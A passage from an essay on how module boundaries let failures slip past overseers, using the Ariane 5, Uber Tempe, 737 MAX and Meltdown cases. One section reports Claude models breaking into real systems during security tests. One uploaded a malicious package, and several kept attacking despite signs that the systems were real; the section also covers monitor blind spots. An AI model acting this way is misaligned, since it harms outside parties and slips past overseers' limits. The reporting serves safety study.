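The invented figure was roughly right for AI agents, but the survey figures vary widely. Much of the variation probably comes from how the surveys defined an interface fault and the stage at which researchers looked for faults. The bottom three rows use the broad definition, so they probably understate what an overseer with good descriptions of the neighbouring modules could catch.

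The row for AI agents probably overstates how many errors an overseer would find, since someone who sees only one agent's work can't be expected to spot every design failure. If the overseer also misses half of those failures when checking single agents, they find 41 errors in 100 instead of 61.

Checking the interfaces as accurately as the modules would catch 18 more errors per 100 in the first row and 61 more in the last. The number of extra false alarms doesn't depend on the share of errors that occur at interfaces, so checking interfaces is much more worthwhile in a system where such errors are common. Adding two more checkers to each module would catch at most six more errors per 100 in any row.

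### No undivided system for comparison

Every system in these surveys was divided into parts. A high share of interface faults might mean that the division created new errors, or that it made local errors so easy to catch that few remained. Researchers would need a comparable undivided system to tell these explanations apart.

Companies that split up an existing program come closest to providing one. *Incidents During Microservice Decomposition* (2025) studies Carbon Health, a healthcare company that recorded over 100 incidents in five years while dramatically changing its software architecture. But a company's software, staff and number of users usually change over five years too, so even a clear rise or fall in incidents would be hard to attribute to the split.

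Experienced developers, systems researchers and expert annotators found or classified the faults in these surveys, so the surveys can't show whether less skilled overseers would have caught the same faults in an undivided system.

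## Accidents in which module boundaries hid the failure

Fault surveys count errors but rarely show how a particular error got past the people looking for it. Accident investigators start from one failure and work back through the designs, reviews and tests that might have stopped it. The accidents below also involved ordinary mistakes and careless management, but in each one someone checked or relied on one part of a system without knowing a fact they needed from outside that part.

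### A module reused on a new rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The official account is *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) by the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, an independent body that the French and European space agencies set up. The trouble began in the inertial reference system, which measures how the rocket is moving and which way it points.

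Part of that system's software came from the older Ariane 4. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal motion into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number exceeded that limit. According to BTW Media's summary of the board's findings, the unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required after such an error. The backup unit was identical and failed at almost the same moment. The engine nozzles swung to their extreme positions (ESA, 1996), and the rocket broke up.

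The specification for the inertial system left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so an overseer who compared the module with its specification couldn't tell that the number would be too large. Tests of the wider flight control system didn't reveal the problem either, because engineers had used simulated outputs in place of the real inertial units. The function that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It kept running because Ariane 4 had needed it to, and the engineers wanted the two rockets to share software.

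The missing check required very little skill. Someone had to compare the largest value the flight would produce with 32,767, which meant knowing both the new rocket's trajectory and the old module's limits. In a passage quoted by This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*, the board notes that the same code protected other, comparable conversions against this error. A careful reader of the code might have asked why this one had no protection, but couldn't have known that it mattered without the trajectory.

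The second unit gave no protection for the same reason that three checkers with a shared blind spot are hardly better than one.

### A pedestrian whose path kept disappearing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

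The car's perception software located each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its label and previous positions. But whenever the label changed, the software ignored the previous positions and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
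| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had tracked a woman walking steadily from left to right for more than four seconds, and anyone who plotted her positions would probably have seen where she was going. But the system never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. The wrong labels were local errors of a kind developers expect from experimental software. They became dangerous because the prediction step worked properly only if labels stayed the same, which the perception step could not ensure.

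The specification also had a gap, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, so one part of the company was preparing for a hazard that another had left out of the design.

When the system finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it deliberately did not brake for one second. Uber had added this pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The pause was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the safety driver time to take over, but no sound alerted the driver when it began. After the pause, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, and it hit the woman at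 39 miles an hour.

The earlier loss of her path probably mattered more than the pause. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once within that limit, it would still have hit her at 31 to 35 miles an hour. It could have stopped if it had predicted her path correctly a few seconds earlier.

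The safety driver, who was the last check, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. The boundary between perception and prediction was therefore not the only cause.

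Still, the braking design depended on an attentive human, and Uber had done little to make sure there was one. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The overseer in Tempe missed a woman in the road, though seeing her took no expertise. The NTSB also cites research showing that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures as those failures become rarer, which is a problem for any plan that has a person watch over mostly reliable modules.

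### The brakes that Uber switched off

The same accident is also the best argument here for separate modules. Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

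Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver had done nothing, the car would have avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures may be too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and the same model of car. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

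Volvo's system had a much narrower task than Uber's, and it could have caught the error without access to Uber's labels or predictions. It also differed from the system it was backing up, unlike the second inertial unit on Ariane 5.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had fixed the incompatibility by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority. It had also removed the one-second pause and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and the car stopped in time. Because the software contained several improvements, the simulation can't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

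### Who saw what in the review of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, the people who had reviewed this aircraft were mostly specialists doing their jobs.

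The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked an international team to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS". However, separate groups had received information about the system in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise.

| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
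|---|---|---|
| FAA certification engineers | Descriptions of MCAS scattered over many documents, often revisions of papers for the previous 737 | A clear account of its inputs, its structure and how far it could move the stabiliser |
| The FAA board that decides pilots' training needs | Limited information about MCAS, and a draft manual from which it had been removed | Enough to judge what would happen if a connected system failed |
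| Boeing's safety assessment | The software requirements up to revision C, for high speeds only | The low-speed function added in revision D |
| Airline pilots | A manual that did not explain MCAS | A description of what it did and how it could fail |

Boeing had designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. After revision C, during flight tests, it extended the system to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The team's chair describes this as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and did not update the safety assessment. The team found no documented safety analysis of any revision after C, although the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E.

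The team concluded that the FAA's training board could not have known the full impact of the change, and so would not have known that its information was insufficient. Unlike an unreadable document, a tidy but incomplete one gives an overseer no reason to ask for more.

The rules for modified aircraft contributed to the problem because they limited the review to each change and the areas it affected. The sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air had not changed since the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review. But a wrong reading from one of these sensors could make MCAS push the nose down. The team recommended that reviewers also examine areas that affect a change.

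Boeing's analysis of combined failures missed the danger in a different way. For these sensors, Boeing analyzed only the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives wrong readings. It had already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis never covered a single sensor giving wrong readings, which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

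MCAS also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would move just over one degree in that time, which a pilot should be able to correct. Boeing also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one, since the pilots would rebalance the aircraft each time. But a faulty sensor could also set off other alarms, which could distract the crew from the moving stabiliser. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance on reaction times, and the team found no studies that supported that guidance.

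The FAA (2022) later listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands among the original design's safety issues. Pilots also lacked a warning that might have helped. DeFazio and Larsen, two members of the US House of Representatives, wrote that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors was inoperable on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft.

The team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It thought engineers who knew the details would have asked for a special analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. This is plausible, but the team made this judgement already knowing how the aircraft had crashed.

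The oversight had other problems besides fragmentation. The FAA office had 45 staff to oversee a Boeing certification organisation of about 1,500, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the design. The FAA had handed safety documents about MCAS back to Boeing for approval, and the team saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did that work. Boeing's engineers had far more of the information and still did not consider MCAS new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker.

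An audit by the US transport department's inspector general, quoted in AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It found that both organisations had followed the established process.

The international team accepted that a safety analysis may be spread over several documents if they are well organised and someone has analysed the function as a whole, but nobody had analysed MCAS as a whole.

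### Processors that kept their promises and leaked

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two weaknesses in the processors of a large share of the world's computers. The chips returned the results specified in their published interface, but the time they took to do so leaked information.

To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, or the program turns out not to have permission, the processor discards the results as if it had never started the instructions. But the discarded work can leave data in the cache, a small, fast memory, and the program can then read that data faster than before.

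Suppose a secret is a number from 0 to 255. An attacker gets the processor to read the secret early and use it to pick one of 256 blocks of memory. The processor discards the result, so the attacker never receives the number directly. The attacker then times a read from each block. If reading block 83 is much faster than reading the others, the secret is 83.

An overseer could have compared every result with the manual and found no fault, because the manual described results but not timing. Finding the problem took people who understood how the chip worked internally and thought of timing as an output. The Ariane 5 problem, a number that was too large, was different because it came from a missing value that someone could have looked up. The leaky concept scores had a flaw similar to the chip's, since they passed on information that their labels did not describe.

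### A test environment that was not sealed

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) locates the misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment.

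The instructions in this case wrongly assumed that the environment had no internet access, whereas nobody had written down the assumption that failed when HBase broke after a change to Hadoop. A program could have tested for internet access by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment, which requires no knowledge of AI or security. The models were also running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is normal in such tests but left one fewer barrier when the isolation failed.

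The models met evidence of the real internet first, and each handled it differently.

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.
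- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, although in most reruns it continued the attack.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found out about the cases after they had happened. It disclosed three of them in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after scanning about 141,000 records. The scan missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth case, which dated from January.

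In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, it generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection made the break-ins possible but doesn't fully explain them.

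One of Anthropic's follow-up experiments supports checking pieces separately. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the original had been during its run. Leaving out the context helped, apparently because it included the model's own reasons for believing it was in a simulation. In the film-review experiment, by contrast, missing context had misled the judges.

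A test of Anthropic's monitors supports the same conclusion. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, after reading that reasoning, it also treated the environment as simulated. Classifiers that Anthropic uses to block cyberattacks by a later model would have stopped all three main incidents. As with the Volvo's brakes, a separate check can help even when it understands less of the situation, provided it does not adopt the main system's mistaken assumption.

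### Successes that leave no accident report

Someone who reads only accident reports could easily conclude that a modular design is more dangerous than an undivided one, even when it is safer. Suppose a modular design exposes 990 of every 1,000 serious errors and the other 10 cause accidents. Investigators will find that a module boundary hid the error in every accident. If an undivided design exposes only 900 errors, the other 100 cause ten times as many accidents, but investigators won't attribute any of them to a module boundary.

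The Tempe investigation provides some evidence of such unrecorded successes. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks while the car drove itself. Either the software or the drivers must have handled nearly all of those encounters, but the NTSB had no reason to determine which.

Aviation has better data on outcomes. The chair of the 737 MAX review puts the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Certifying aircraft largely part by part is evidently compatible with a very good safety record, although pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contribute to it. According to the review, most of the safety issues the FAA manages come from problems noticed in service, in production or by engineers, and acting on them generally prevents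 a fatal accident. The review does not count the accidents prevented this way or record how much of the aircraft the people who noticed the problems could see.

Anthropic's search is the closest thing to a count of such cases. It covered about 481 million records, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for a model to review. The search found no further cases as serious as the four. But many of the records had nothing to do with security tests, so four in 481 million isn't the failure rate of sealed environments. Anthropic was also looking for breaches, so it would not have counted the times a boundary stopped one.

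Hindsight makes these cases look clearer than they were. After a rocket has exploded, it is easier to see which of its thousands of numbers needed checking, but an overseer has to choose which ones to check before the launch. The accident reports also don't show how many equally suspicious numbers turned out to be harmless.
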